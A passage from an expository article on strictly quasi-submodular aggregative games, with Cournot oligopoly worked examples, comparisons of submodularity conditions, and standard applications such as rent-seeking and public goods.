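# Strictly Quasi-Submodular Aggregative Games

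## Games in which only one's own action and a total matter

In game theory, an aggregative game is one in which a player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and an aggregate of everybody's actions, such as their sum. The usual example is competing producers of a single commodity. A copper mine's revenue depends on how much copper it sells and on the world price, which depends on how much all mines sell together. How the other mines' sales are divided among them doesn't affect its revenue. Fishing boats on a shared ground and lobbyists who spend money to win the same contract face the same structure.

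An aggregative game is strictly quasi-submodular if, whenever a lower action is at least as good as a higher one at some value of the aggregate, it is strictly better at every larger value. A rise in the total can therefore make a player prefer to fish or produce less, but never more. Economists isolated the condition in the early 2000s while generalising the result that firms in an oligopoly produce more and earn less when they copy their most profitable competitor than when each works out its own best interest. The explanation depends mostly on the order structure of the payoffs and needs very few assumptions about markets.

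### Three firms and one price

A game consists of a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every possible profile, which is a combination of one action per player.

Take three firms that sell an identical good. Each chooses a quantity, all at the same time. If the quantities add up to Q, buyers pay 100 − Q per unit (and nothing once Q reaches 100). Every unit costs 10 to make. As long as Q is below 100, a firm that makes q units earns

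(100 − Q)q − 10q = (90 − Q)q.

This is a small case of the oligopoly model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. The game is symmetric because the firms choose from the same quantities and have the same profit formula. If two firms swap quantities, they also swap profits, and the third firm's profit stays the same.

Suppose first that the three firms act together to maximize their joint profit, (90 − Q)Q. Their joint optimum is Q = 45. If they split this output equally, each firm produces 15 units and earns a profit of 675 at a price of 55.

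The firms will not keep to 15 units each if each looks only to its own profit. When the other two make 30 units between them, a firm making q earns (60 − q)q, which is largest at q = 30, double its share. This is the firm's best reply, the action that maximises a player's payoff given what the others do. It pushes the price down to 40 and earns the firm 900, a gain of 225. The other two, still making 15, now earn 450 each, a loss of 225 apiece. Economists call an effect that falls on others, and that the chooser has no reason to count, an externality. In this market it is negative, because one more unit from any firm lowers the price by 1, and every other firm then loses 1 on each unit it sells.

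If the others make R units in total, a firm's best reply is (90 − R)/2. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions. With three identical firms each making q units, this requires q = (90 − 2q)/2, so q = 22.5. Total output is then 67.5, the price is 32.5 and each firm earns 506.25. If one firm cut its output to 20 or raised it to 25 while the others stayed at 22.5, it would earn 500.

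| Situation | Outputs | Total | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 15, 15, 15 | 45 | 55 | 675 each |
| One firm plays its best reply to the joint optimum | 30, 15, 15 | 60 | 40 | 900, 450, 450 |
| Nash equilibrium | 22.5, 22.5, 22.5 | 67.5 | 32.5 | 506.25 each |

In the Nash equilibrium, each firm is responding as well as it can to the others' output, but each earns 168.75 less than it would if every firm produced 15 units. Firms that took the price as given would produce even more, 30 units each, and earn zero profit.

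Little of this depends on the straight-line demand curve. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) allows any price that falls with output at a constant or growing rate until it reaches zero, and any cost that rises with output at a constant or growing rate. If the first unit is also worth making, a firm's profit has a single peak in its own quantity, and there is exactly one positive Nash quantity. The paper also restricts firms to a finite grid of quantities that contains the Nash quantity, for technical reasons related to learning over time. In the three-firm market, a grid with steps of 2.5 would work, since it includes 15, 22.5 and 30.

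### The definition

The profit formula (90 − Q)q contains no trace of how the other firms split their output between them. Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2002), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small*, turn that observation into a definition. A symmetric aggregative game has

- n players;
- one set S of actions, common to all of them and ordered from low to high (a set of real numbers is enough);
- an aggregator g, which turns a profile s₁, …, sₙ into a single number x, and which is symmetric and increasing;
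- one payoff function π(s, x), the same for everybody, so that player i receives π(sᵢ, g(s₁, …, sₙ)).

For the three firms, g is the sum and π(q, Q) is (90 − Q)q.

S has an order because the theory depends on comparing higher and lower actions. The order is obvious for quantities or hours of effort. For actions like "stay" and "leave", the modeler has to choose the order, and a game may satisfy an order condition under one choice and fail it under another.

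Symmetry requires that the players share S and π, and that the aggregator give the same x however the actions are shuffled among them. A weighted sum such as 2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ would violate the second requirement. At any given profile, all players face the same x, because x includes every player's action. If one player earns more than another, the whole difference must therefore come from their own actions. In the profile (30, 15, 15), all three firms face a total of 60 and earn 30 on each unit, so the firm that sells twice as much earns exactly twice as much. Much of the theory relies on this way of comparing two players at a profile, which only requires comparing π(s, x) with π(s′, x) at the same x.

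"Increasing" means that x does not fall when one player raises an action and the others keep theirs fixed. A decreasing aggregator would also work, with the statements reversed. Alós-Ferrer and Ania point out that one could describe the Cournot market by its price, which falls as output rises.

### The sum and the minimum

The sum is strictly increasing, because it rises whenever any action rises, but the minimum is only weakly increasing. The minimum appears in a well-known model of teamwork, in which several kinds of specialised labour are all indispensable and output depends on whoever does least. In the version that Alós-Ferrer and Ania use, a player who puts in effort s receives a·min(s₁, …, sₙ) − b·s, with a larger than b. Suppose a is 2, b is 1, and three people put in 3, 5 and 8. They receive 3, 1 and −2. If the second person goes from 5 to 6, the minimum stays at 3, so that person's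 payoff falls by 1 and the others' payoffs don't change. If the aggregate were the sum, it would have changed for all three players.

Statements with "at least as good" in them hold whether the aggregator is the sum or the minimum, but statements with "strictly better" in them can fail under the minimum. Let each player choose an action s of 0 or 1 and receive −s·x, where x is the aggregate. The two actions tie at x = 0, and the lower action is strictly better at every higher x, as strict quasi-submodularity requires. Now suppose everyone starts at 0 and one player switches to 1. Under the sum, x rises to 1, so the switcher receives −1 and does strictly worse than the others, who receive 0. Under the minimum, x stays at 0 and everyone receives 0. The strict comparison fails here because strict quasi-submodularity breaks ties only when x changes, and one player's upward move may leave the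 minimum unchanged. Ding and colleagues describe their aggregator as "monotone increasing", which has to mean strictly increasing if the strict inequalities they derive are to hold in every case.

### Pairs that no profile produces

The payoff function must give a value for every pair (s, x), including pairs that can never occur. For example, a firm cannot make 80 units in a market whose total is 67.5. If three players each choose 0 or 1 and the aggregator is the sum, no player can have chosen 0 when the total is 3, or 1 when the total is 0.

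One can leave such pairs out when finding Nash equilibria, but the order conditions require them because they hold x fixed while s varies. For example, they compare a player's payoffs from choosing 0 and 1 when the total is 3, which involves π(0, 3), a payoff that no play of the game yields. Alós-Ferrer and Ania therefore define π for every action combined with every value on the aggregate's scale, and Ding and colleagues do much the same.

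Suppose that in the three-player game 0 earns more than 1 when the total is 1 and when it is 2. If π(0, 3) is set above π(1, 3), the condition can hold. If it is set below, the higher action becomes better as the total rises, and the condition fails. But a player who chooses 0 can never face a total of 3, so the two versions have identical payoffs at all eight profiles, and hence the same best replies and Nash equilibria. Whether a game is quasi-submodular therefore depends on the particular π and g used to write it down, and the payoffs at actual profiles are not always enough to determine it.

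This seldom causes trouble in applications, because a formula supplies the missing values and they can be interpreted sensibly. For example, (90 − Q)q equals 1,800 at q = 80 and Q = 67.5. No firm could earn this profit, since its own output would exceed the market total, but a manager would calculate it if they saw a price of 32.5 and assumed the firm could sell 80 units at that price.

Even when a pair of own action and total is possible, comparing it with another is often hypothetical. Asking whether a firm in the Nash equilibrium would rather make 30 units than 22.5, with the total held at 67.5, assumes that its rivals cut their combined output by 7.5 units at the same time. The firm's best reply instead takes its rivals' output as fixed, so the total rises if the firm makes more.

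### Changing the scale of the aggregate

Total output can be measured in tonnes, or by its square or logarithm, as long as a bigger total always gets a bigger number. Formally, let φ be a strictly increasing function, replace the total x with φ(x), and adjust π so that every player still receives the same payoff as before. Order conditions are unaffected because they depend only on which of two actions is better at a given aggregate and which of two aggregates is larger. Statements about amounts do change, such as how much a player's gain from a higher action shrinks when the aggregate rises by one unit.

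In a rent-seeking contest, each player i spends sᵢ for a chance at a prize worth V and wins with probability sᵢʳ/(s₁ʳ + … + sₙʳ), where r describes how effective heavy spending is. The aggregate can be either the sum of the r-th powers or the r-th root of that sum. If r is 2 and two players spend 3 and 4, the sum is 25 and its root is 5, but the player who spent 3 wins with probability 9/25 whichever aggregate is used.

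Alós-Ferrer and Ania prefer the root for a separate reason. To compare games with different numbers of players, they require that the aggregate be built up one player at a time by the same rule, and that a lone player's aggregate equal that player's action. The root meets both requirements. For example, a third contestant who spends 12 raises it from 5 to 13, which can be calculated from the 5 and the 12 alone. The plain sum and the minimum also meet both, but the sum of squares fails the second, because a lone player who spends 3 would have an aggregate of 9. The rule also lets one write payoffs in terms of one's own action and the aggregate of the others, which is how most textbooks set up best replies.

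### Where the idea came from

Reinhard Selten introduced aggregative games in 1970, in a German monograph on the pricing policy of firms with many products, and used their structure to make equilibria easier to find. The usual method is to solve for n mutually consistent best replies, which involves as many unknowns as players. Selten instead worked out what each player would do in an equilibrium with a given total Q, including that player's own action. For the three firms, substituting R = Q − q into the best reply q = (90 − R)/2 gives q = 90 − Q. The three outputs must add up to Q, so 3(90 − Q) = Q, which gives Q = 67.5. With fifty firms whose costs all differed, there would still be only one unknown.

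Economists have reinvented the device several times. Dickson (2017), in *Multiple-aggregate games*, lists "cumulative best reply", "inclusive reaction function" and "backward reaction correspondence" as names for it. Richard Cornes and Roger Hartley call it the replacement function. It gives the amount that, if removed from the total, the player would choose to put back in response to what is left.

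Pradeep Dubey, Andreu Mas-Colell and Martin Shubik arrived at the same structure in 1980 through the theory of markets. They asked when trade among strategic agents is efficient, assuming that traders' names do not matter and that individual actions affect prices only through the average. With finitely many traders and smooth payoffs, the equilibria are in general inefficient, much as the three firms fall short of their joint optimum. With a continuum of traders, each is too small to move the average and rightly takes prices as given, so the inefficiency disappears, at least in markets where trade takes place.

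Luis Corchón's 1994 paper made aggregative games a subject in their own right. It allowed aggregates other than the sum, and studied how equilibria respond to outside changes when a player's marginal payoff decreases in both the player's own action and the total. One result is that the entry of another player raises the total and lowers each existing player's action. In the Cournot example, a fourth firm lowers output per firm from 22.5 to 18 and raises total output from 67.5 to 72.

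### How far the class extends

Many games that do not look aggregative become so after a change of variables. In *Disguised Aggregative Games*, Cornes and Hartley (2001) start from a narrow definition, in which the aggregate is the plain sum of actions but payoff functions may differ between players. They then ask which other aggregates would let Selten's method work. The method requires both a player's payoff and best reply to depend only on the player's own action and some number t. If t = x₁² + x₂³ + x₃⁴, the effect of player 1's action on t is 2x₁, which player 1 knows. If t = x₁x₂ + x₃², the effect is x₂, so player 1 must find out player 2's action. Cornes and Hartley prove that, for smooth and strictly increasing t, the method works only if t is a rescaled sum of separate terms, one for each player. Relabeling each player's term as that player's action then recovers the plain sum. Rent-seeking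 contests with general r and some models of firms with differentiated products become aggregative in this way.

Later writers often call games with such an additively separable aggregate "generalized aggregative games". Alós-Ferrer and Ania use the same adjective, in brackets, for a game with any symmetric and increasing aggregate, so a theorem about games with this label in one paper may not hold for those in another. Quasi-aggregative games, which Martin Kaae Jensen studied in 2010, are a still wider class, in which each player's payoff may depend on that player's own function of what the opponents do. Dickson extends the idea to players in groups, where each group has its own total. The leading example is buyers and sellers in a market.

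In a two-player game, requiring payoffs to depend only on one's own action and the total rules nothing out, because subtracting one's own action from the total gives the opponent's. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) includes an arms race in which a country's payoff depends on its own arms x and its lead x − y over its rival. That lead equals 2x − (x + y), so the country's own arms and the total determine its payoff.

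With three or more players, requiring payoffs to depend only on one's own action and a total can rule out some games. For example, suppose three shops stand on a street that runs from 0 to 100, with customers spread evenly along it who each walk to the nearest shop. Your shop is at 50. If the others are at 40 and 60, you serve the stretch from 45 to 55. If they are at 20 and 80, you serve 35 to 65, three times as much, though the positions add up to 150 in both cases. No other continuous, strictly increasing aggregate would work either. If the left-hand shop moves a little to the right, the aggregate rises, and the right-hand shop can then move left until the aggregate returns to its original value. Your position and the aggregate are then the same as before, but you have fewer customers on both sides.

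The continuity condition matters because, with finitely many actions, the total can encode the entire distribution of actions. Suppose there are three positions on the street, and each shop adds 1 to the total at the lowest position, 10 at the middle and 100 at the highest. A total of 201 then means two shops at the top and one at the bottom. This total is symmetric and rises whenever a shop moves up, and its digits give the number of shops at each position. With this aggregator, every symmetric game with three ordered actions and at most nine players is aggregative, and larger games need only a larger base. Alós-Ferrer and Ania remark that the class of aggregative games "may be rather large", and among finite games it includes every symmetric one. The form π(s, x) alone therefore rules out almost nothing in finite games, so any results about them must come from how the ranking of actions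 changes as x increases.

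## Submodular, quasi-submodular and strictly quasi-submodular payoffs

Four common conditions formalize the idea that a larger total makes higher actions less attractive to players. Submodularity and strict submodularity concern how much a player gains by choosing the higher of two actions, while quasi-submodularity and strict quasi-submodularity concern only which action is better.

All four compare two actions at one value of the aggregate and then compare the same two actions at another value. Let s″ be the higher action and s′ the lower one, and let x″ be the larger aggregate and x′ the smaller one. A payoff function π is

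- submodular if the gain π(s″, x) − π(s′, x) never rises as x rises;
- strictly submodular if this gain always falls as x rises;
- quasi-submodular if, whenever s″ is at least as good as s′ at x″, it is at least as good at x′, and whenever s″ is strictly better at x″, it is strictly better at x′;
- strictly quasi-submodular if, whenever s″ is at least as good as s′ at x″, it is strictly better at x′.

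Each condition must hold for every pair of actions and every pair of aggregates. In its contrapositive form, strict quasi-submodularity requires that if s′ is at least as good as s″ at x′, then s′ is strictly better than s″ at x″. Ding and colleagues list both forms in their definition, although either is enough.

The market with three firms is strictly quasi-submodular but not strictly submodular. At a fixed total Q, a firm that makes 30 units earns 450 more than a firm that makes 15 if Q is 60, and 337.5 more if Q is 67.5. The two quantities earn the same at Q = 90, where the price equals the unit cost of 10, and the larger quantity earns 75 less at Q = 95. Once Q reaches 100, the price stays at zero, so the larger quantity earns 150 less at every higher total. The gain from making more never rises with Q, so the market is submodular, but the gain stops falling at 100, so the market is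 not strictly submodular. It is still strictly quasi-submodular because, for any two different quantities, the larger one earns more when Q is below 90, the same at 90, and less above 90.

### Joins, meets and derivatives

The term "submodular" comes from lattice theory. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a join, the lowest element at least as high as both, and a meet, the highest element no higher than either. For pairs (s, x), the join consists of the larger first component and the larger second component, and the meet consists of the smaller ones. For example, (30, 60) and (15, 90) have the join (30, 90) and the meet (15, 60).

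Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, uses the lattice definition from Donald Topkis's 1998 book on the subject. A function f is submodular if, for all elements a and b,

f(a ∧ b) + f(a ∨ b) ≤ f(a) + f(b),

where ∧ stands for the meet and ∨ for the join. It is strictly submodular if the inequality is strict whenever a and b are unordered, meaning that neither is at least as high as the other in every component.

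If a is at least as high as b in both components, the join is a and the meet is b, so the two sides are equal and the inequality has no content. That leaves pairs like a = (s″, x′) and b = (s′, x″), for which it becomes

π(s′, x′) + π(s″, x″) ≤ π(s″, x′) + π(s′, x″).

Moving one term from each side to the other gives

π(s″, x″) − π(s′, x″) ≤ π(s″, x′) − π(s′, x′),

which is the requirement that the gain from the higher action not rise with the aggregate. In the three-firm market, the pairs (30, 60) and (15, 90) give 450 + 0 on the left of the lattice inequality and 900 + 0 on the right. The lattice form and the difference form therefore agree when an action is a single number. If an action had several components, such as a firm's outputs of two products, the lattice form would also restrict how those components interact with each other.

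A third test applies to smooth payoffs. If s and x range over intervals and π is twice continuously differentiable, π is submodular exactly when the cross-derivative ∂²π/∂s∂x is zero or negative everywhere. This is because the gain from a higher action changes between x′ and x″ by the integral of the cross-derivative over the rectangle spanned by the two actions and the two aggregates. For (90 − Q)q the cross-derivative is −1. A cross-derivative that is negative everywhere makes π strictly submodular, but the converse is false. With the payoff −s·x² and x ≥ 0, the gain from a higher action falls as x rises, though the cross-derivative, −2x, is zero at x = 0.

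If the cross-derivative is never positive, π is quasi-submodular, and if it is always negative, π is strictly quasi-submodular. Either condition may still hold when the cross-derivative is positive somewhere, because the gain from a higher action can rise over some range without changing sign.

The lattice and difference forms of quasi-submodularity are not equivalent, even when actions are single numbers. Schipper's lattice definition requires that f(a ∨ b) ≥ f(b) imply f(a) ≥ f(a ∧ b), and the same with strict inequalities, along with a matching pair of conditions that starts from the meet. If b is (s′, x″), this compares two actions at a fixed aggregate, as before. But b can also be (s″, x′), which gives a comparison of two aggregates at a fixed action. If the larger aggregate is at least as good as the smaller for a player who chooses s″, it must also be at least as good for a player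 who chooses s′.

The difference form has no such requirement. Suppose action 0 gives a payoff of 0 when x is 0 and −1 when x is 1, while action 1 gives 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1. Action 1 is better at both values of x, so the difference form of quasi-submodularity and its strict version both hold. The lattice form fails because a rise in x increases the payoff from action 1 but decreases the payoff from action 0.

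The problem does not arise for ordinary submodularity, because one can rearrange the same inequality to compare actions at a fixed aggregate or aggregates at a fixed action. Leininger (2004), in *Fending Off One Means Fending Off All*, gives both versions as equivalent. The extra requirement in the lattice form of quasi-submodularity also holds automatically if a larger aggregate hurts every player whose action is above the lowest one, as in a market where the price falls with total output. Schipper's main proof compares only actions at a fixed aggregate, so it needs quasi-submodularity only in the difference form.

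### Two actions

If players can choose only 0 or 1, all four conditions are about a single function,

d(x) = π(1, x) − π(0, x).

In any profile where both actions occur, d(x) is how much more the players who chose 1 earn than the players who chose 0.

Submodularity means that d never rises, and strict submodularity means that it always falls. Quasi-submodularity means that d is positive at first, then zero, then negative, though any of these stretches may be missing. Strict quasi-submodularity also requires that d be zero at most once.

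Suppose x can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, for example when three players choose and the aggregate is the sum of their choices. The values d(0) and d(3) each involve a payoff that no profile produces, but the conditions still require these values. Five examples are enough to distinguish the conditions.

| d at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Submodular | Strictly submodular | Quasi-submodular | Strictly quasi-submodular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
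| 2, 1, 0, −1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 3, 0, −1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1, 3, 0, 0 | no | no | yes | no |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | no | no | no | no |

Suppose a person can go to a small beach (1) or stay at home (0), and the advantage of going is (1, 3, 0, −1) as the total x rises from 0 to 3. Some company makes the beach more pleasant, so the advantage first rises from 1 to 3, and submodularity fails. The beach then becomes crowded, and the advantage falls to zero at x = 2 and is negative at x = 3. A rise in the total never makes someone who prefers to stay at home prefer to go.

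With (1, 1, 0, 0), the gain never rises, but strict quasi-submodularity fails because the two actions tie at x = 2 and still tie when the total rises to x = 3. With (1, 3, 0, 0), the gain rises and the tie also repeats, so only quasi-submodularity holds. In the last example, action 1 is worse at x = 1 and better again at x = 2, which none of the conditions allow.

The implications are the following, and they hold for any number of actions:

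- strictly submodular ⇒ submodular ⇒ quasi-submodular;
- strictly submodular ⇒ strictly quasi-submodular ⇒ quasi-submodular.

Strict submodularity implies strict quasi-submodularity. If the higher action is at least as good at x″, the gain there is zero or more, and the gain at x′ is larger, so it must be positive. Submodularity implies quasi-submodularity by the same argument, except that the gain at x′ may equal the gain at x″.

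Submodularity and strict quasi-submodularity do not imply each other. If d is (1, 1, 0, 0), the game is submodular but not strictly quasi-submodular, and the reverse holds if d is (1, 3, 0, −1). A game can also satisfy both without being strictly submodular. For example, d = (−1, −1, −1, −1) never rises and is never zero, but it never falls.

### Changing the scale of payoffs

Submodularity is a cardinal condition because it compares the sizes of payoff differences, while quasi-submodularity is ordinal because it depends only on which of two payoffs is larger. Replacing every payoff π with F(π), where F is strictly increasing, keeps every player's ranking of outcomes but can change the differences between payoffs. It therefore preserves quasi-submodularity but may not preserve submodularity.

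Suppose action 0 pays 0, 2, 3 and 4 at the four totals, and action 1 pays 2, 3, 3 and 3. Then d is (2, 1, 0, −1), and the game is strictly submodular. Squaring all the payoffs preserves their order because none is negative. Action 0 then pays 0, 4, 9 and 16, action 1 pays 4, 9, 9 and 9, and d becomes (4, 5, 0, −7). The gain now rises from 4 to 5, so the game is no longer submodular. The signs of d are unchanged, so the game is still strictly quasi-submodular. An F that multiplies payoffs by a positive constant and adds another constant always preserves both versions of submodularity, but a curved F may not.

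The quasi conditions still hold even if the scale depends on the total. In the beach example, multiplying everyone's payoff by 1/4 when the total is 1, and leaving it unchanged otherwise, changes d from (1, 3, 0, −1) to (1, 0.75, 0, −1), which is strictly submodular. All players in a given profile face the same total, so their ranking by payoff stays the same. But best replies can change, because a player who switches actions usually changes the total and so compares payoffs on different scales. Only a transformation that is the same at every total is sure to preserve both the ranking of players and their best replies.

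Quasi-submodularity, the ordinal condition, is often enough for results that rest on comparing players within a profile. Leininger's 2004 paper proves its main theorem for submodular games and extends it to quasi-submodular ones in an appendix. The 2006 journal version, *Fending off one means fending off all*, replaces submodularity with quasi-submodularity in the subtitle and abstract.

A fee that depends only on a player's own action preserves submodularity but can break quasi-submodularity. Suppose the beach starts to charge an entrance fee that lowers each visitor's payoff by 2. This lowers d by 2 at every total, from (1, 3, 0, −1) to (−1, 1, −2, −3). A person would now stay at home if the total were 0 and go if it were 1, so quasi-submodularity fails. In a submodular game, the gain never rises with the total, and this remains true when a fee lowers it by the same amount at every total.

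The converse also holds. If the gain from some higher action rises between two totals, a fee between the two gains makes that action worse at the smaller total and better at the larger one, which violates quasi-submodularity. A payoff function is therefore submodular exactly when it remains quasi-submodular under every schedule of fees on actions. An economist studying taxes on output or effort has a reason to check for submodularity, even if a theorem about the untaxed game needs only quasi-submodularity.

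The underlying difficulty is that quasi-submodularity, unlike submodularity, can be lost when functions are added. Quah and Strulovici, in *Aggregating the single crossing property*, study the opposite case, in which higher actions become more attractive as the other variable rises. They find the precise conditions under which the sum of two functions keeps this property, and apply them to games in which players face uncertainty. Uncertainty matters because an expected payoff is a weighted sum. Suppose that d at the beach is (1, 3, 0, −1) in sunshine and (−2, −2, −2, −2) in rain, and that the two are equally likely. Both are strictly quasi-submodular, but the expected advantage of going is (−0.5, 0.5, −1, −1.5), which isn't even quasi-submodular.

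The same arithmetic shows why one has to check every pair of actions when there are more than two. Suppose that at totals 0, 1, 2 and 3, action 0 always has payoff 0, action 1 has payoffs (1, 3, 0, −1) and action 2 has payoffs (−1, 1, −2, −3). The step from 0 to 1 is strictly quasi-submodular, and so is the step from 1 to 2, which always lowers the payoff by 2. But action 2 is worse than action 0 when the total is 0 and better when it is 1, so the game is not quasi-submodular. For submodularity, checking neighbouring actions is enough, because the gain from a long step is the sum of the gains from the short ones.

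### Competing meanings of "strict"

Most authors define quasi-submodularity by two clauses, "weak implies weak" and "strict implies strict", which reverse the single-crossing property that Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon set out in 1994. Athey (2001) uses that property for players with private information, called the player's type. If a low type weakly prefers the higher of two actions, so do all higher types, and the same is true of strict preference. In an aggregative game, x takes the place of the type, and quasi-submodularity requires that a weak or strict preference for the higher action at one value of x also hold at all lower values.

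Alós-Ferrer and Ania state both clauses, and the published version of their paper, *The evolutionary stability of perfectly competitive behavior* (2005), keeps the same definition. *Unbeatable Imitation* also states both clauses, as does Schipper, who uses the more demanding lattice form.

Neither clause implies the other. If d is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, "weak implies weak" holds because action 1 is at least as good as action 0 at both totals, but "strict implies strict" fails because action 1 is strictly better only at the larger total. If d is −1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1, "strict implies strict" holds because action 1 is never strictly better, but "weak implies weak" fails because action 1 is as good as action 0 only at the larger total. In both cases, the higher action becomes more attractive as the total rises.

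Definitions of the strict version vary more. In the appendix to the 2004 working paper, Leininger defines quasi-submodularity with one clause: if the higher action is no better than the lower one at some aggregate, it is no better at any larger aggregate. This is the contrapositive of "strict implies strict". Leininger then calls a game strictly quasi-submodular "if all inequalities are strict ones". Read literally, this means that if the higher action is strictly worse at some aggregate, it is strictly worse at every larger one. That is the contrapositive of "weak implies weak", which is missing from the paper's ordinary definition.

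Read literally, strict quasi-submodularity does not imply quasi-submodularity, although a strict condition ought to imply the weak one. With d = (0, 1, 1, 1), the higher action is never strictly worse, so the strict condition holds vacuously. But the game is not quasi-submodular under the paper's own definition, because players are indifferent at x = 0 and prefer the higher action at every larger total.

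Leininger's theorem would also fail on this reading. The theorem states that if players using one action earn at least as much as a single deviator, they also earn at least as much as any number of deviators who all switch to the same other action. Suppose d is (0, 0, 1, 1), which again is never negative, and three players all choose 0. If one of them switches to 1, the total is 1 and everybody earns the same. If a second player switches, the total is 2 and the two who switched each earn 1 more than the player who didn't. The literal wording of the 2004 paper is therefore probably not the condition its theorem requires.

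Ding and colleagues' definition, "weak implies strict", avoids these problems and implies both clauses of ordinary quasi-submodularity. If the higher action is at least as good at x″, it is strictly better at x′, and therefore at least as good there. If it is strictly better at x″, it is also at least as good there, so it is strictly better at x′.

This definition also allows one tie between each pair of actions, as it must to cover ordinary markets. In the three-firm example, all quantities earn zero when the total is 90, so a condition that ruled out ties would exclude this market. Allowing ties over a range of totals would leave some comparisons undecided. Under "weak implies strict", one of the two actions is strictly better once the aggregate moves away from a tie. Theorems about imitation and evolution can then have strict conclusions without assuming separately that there are no ties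 at the optimum, as Alós-Ferrer and Ania must for their strict results.

### Search, minimum effort and public goods

In some games a larger total makes higher actions more attractive. Peter Diamond's 1982 model of search, in a version simplified by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, describes an economy in which people produce goods at a cost and must find someone to trade with before they can consume. A person's chance of finding a partner is proportional to that person's own effort s and to the total effort x, which the model interprets as employment. The payoff is

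αsx − C(s),

with α positive. The gain from a higher effort is α(s″ − s′)x − (C(s″) − C(s′)), which rises with x. Payoffs with this property are supermodular, the opposite of submodular.

Suppose three people each choose an effort of 0 or 1, α is 1, and an effort of 1 costs 1.5. Then d is (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5), which changes from negative to positive and so violates quasi-submodularity. A person who searches alone loses 0.5, but a person who searches when both others do earns 1.5. So there is one Nash equilibrium in which everybody searches and another in which nobody does. Diamond built his model to show that an economy can have several natural rates of unemployment in this way.

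A supermodular game can still be quasi-submodular if the total never gets large enough to change the sign of d. If searching costs 5 instead of 1.5, d is (−5, −4, −3, −2) for three people. The gain rises with the total, so the game is strictly supermodular. It is also strictly quasi-submodular, because searching is worse than not searching at every total from 0 to 3. With seven people, the total could reach 7, where d would be 2, so quasi-submodularity would fail.

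Other games are submodular and supermodular at once. This requires the gain from a higher action to be the same at every total, and it happens exactly when the payoff separates into one part that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the aggregate:

π(s, x) = h₁(s) + h₂(x).

*Unbeatable Imitation* cites a general version of this result from Topkis's book. For a payoff π(s, x), the proof uses any fixed action s₀ as a reference point. If π(s, x) − π(s₀, x) doesn't depend on x, we can call it h₁(s). Then π(s, x) = h₁(s) + h₂(x), where h₂(x) = π(s₀, x).

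The teamwork game in which output depends on the lowest effort has this form. A player receives a·x − b·s, where x is the minimum effort, so raising effort from s′ to s″ changes the payoff by −b(s″ − s′) at every x. This change doesn't fall as x rises, so the game isn't strictly submodular. But it is strictly quasi-submodular if b is positive, because higher effort is then strictly worse at any fixed x. If effort has no cost (b = 0), all efforts tie at every x and strict quasi-submodularity fails.

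The minimum also works as an aggregator when effort is costly, because there are no ties to break. A player who puts in less effort than a teammate earns more, even if one player's change of action leaves the minimum unchanged.

Simple public goods work in the same way. Suppose x is the total contribution to a flood barrier, and a person who contributes s receives B(x) − C(s), where B is the benefit from the barrier and C is the cost of contributing. With the total held fixed, the gain from raising one's contribution from s′ to s″ is −(C(s″) − C(s′)), whatever the shape of B. The game is strictly quasi-submodular if a larger contribution always costs more, but not if two different contributions cost the same, because they then give the same payoff at every total.

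Submodularity is compatible with both beneficial and harmful externalities. A larger total benefits everyone in a public goods game, but it hurts every firm that sells anything in the three-firm market. Adding some function of x to everybody's payoff can turn a harmful externality into a beneficial one without changing the gain from a higher action, and the difference forms of all four conditions depend only on that gain.

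Players can be willing to choose the higher action even when the gain at a fixed total is negative. Suppose three people can each contribute 0 or 1 to the barrier, contributing costs 1, and every unit contributed is worth 1.5 to each of them. Whatever the others do, each person gains 0.5 by contributing. But at a fixed total, d is −1. If two people contribute, for example, they receive 2 each and the third person receives 3.

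## The standard examples, checked one by one

Most of the standard examples of quasi-submodular aggregative games come from the study of oligopoly, shared natural resources and lobbying. Alós-Ferrer and Ania and Schipper between them cover the usual list. Nearly all of these games have payoffs of the form

π(s, x) = w(x)·u(s) − C(s),

where u(s) rises strictly with the player's own action. In a market, w(x) is the price, u(s) is the quantity a firm sells and C(s) is its cost. The gain from a higher action is then

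π(s″, x) − π(s′, x) = w(x)[u(s″) − u(s′)] − [C(s″) − C(s′)].

The aggregate x affects this gain only through w(x). If w falls strictly as x rises, so does the gain, and the game is strictly submodular for any C. If w never rises but is flat in places, the game is submodular. It is also strictly quasi-submodular unless some player is indifferent between two actions at a value that w takes at more than one x.

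| Game | Aggregate x | w(x) | u(s) | C(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot oligopoly | sum of quantities | price P(x) | s | cost of production |
| Cournot with differentiated goods | sum of s^β | βθ/x^(1−θ) | s^β | cost of production |
| Generalized Nash demand game | sum of demands | probability p(x) | s | 0 |
| Tragedy of the commons | sum of inputs | average output A(x) | s | s |
| Common-pool resource | sum of investments | α − βx | s | −c(e − s) |
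| Rent-seeking contest | sum of s^r | V/x | s^r | s |

### Cournot oligopoly

In a Cournot market, the gain from making q″ units instead of q′ is P(Q)(q″ − q′) − [C(q″) − C(q′)]. Schipper (2005), in *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, states as a lemma that the game is strictly submodular if the price falls strictly with total output. The lemma requires no assumption about costs because the extra cost of the larger quantity is the same at every total.

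Costs can therefore take forms that cause problems elsewhere in oligopoly theory. Suppose each firm in the three-firm market must pay a set-up cost of 600 if it produces anything at all. The game is still strictly quasi-submodular, but it no longer has a symmetric equilibrium, in which all three firms produce the same amount. If all three made 22.5 units, each would earn 506.25 before the set-up cost and lose money after it. In equilibrium, two firms make 30 units each and earn 300 after the set-up cost, while the third stays out because it could earn at most 225 before paying the 600.

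A flat stretch of demand is more serious. Suppose a government buys enough of the good to keep the price from falling below 10, and making q units costs q². At a price of 10, a firm earns 24 from either 4 or 6 units. These quantities tie at every total for which the government supports the price, so strict quasi-submodularity fails. In the original three-firm market, the flat stretch at a price of zero is harmless because every unit costs something to make.

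If the price is α − βQ and every unit costs c, a firm's best reply satisfies βq = α − βQ − c. Adding this up over n firms gives a Nash total of

Q = n/(n + 1) · (α − c)/β,

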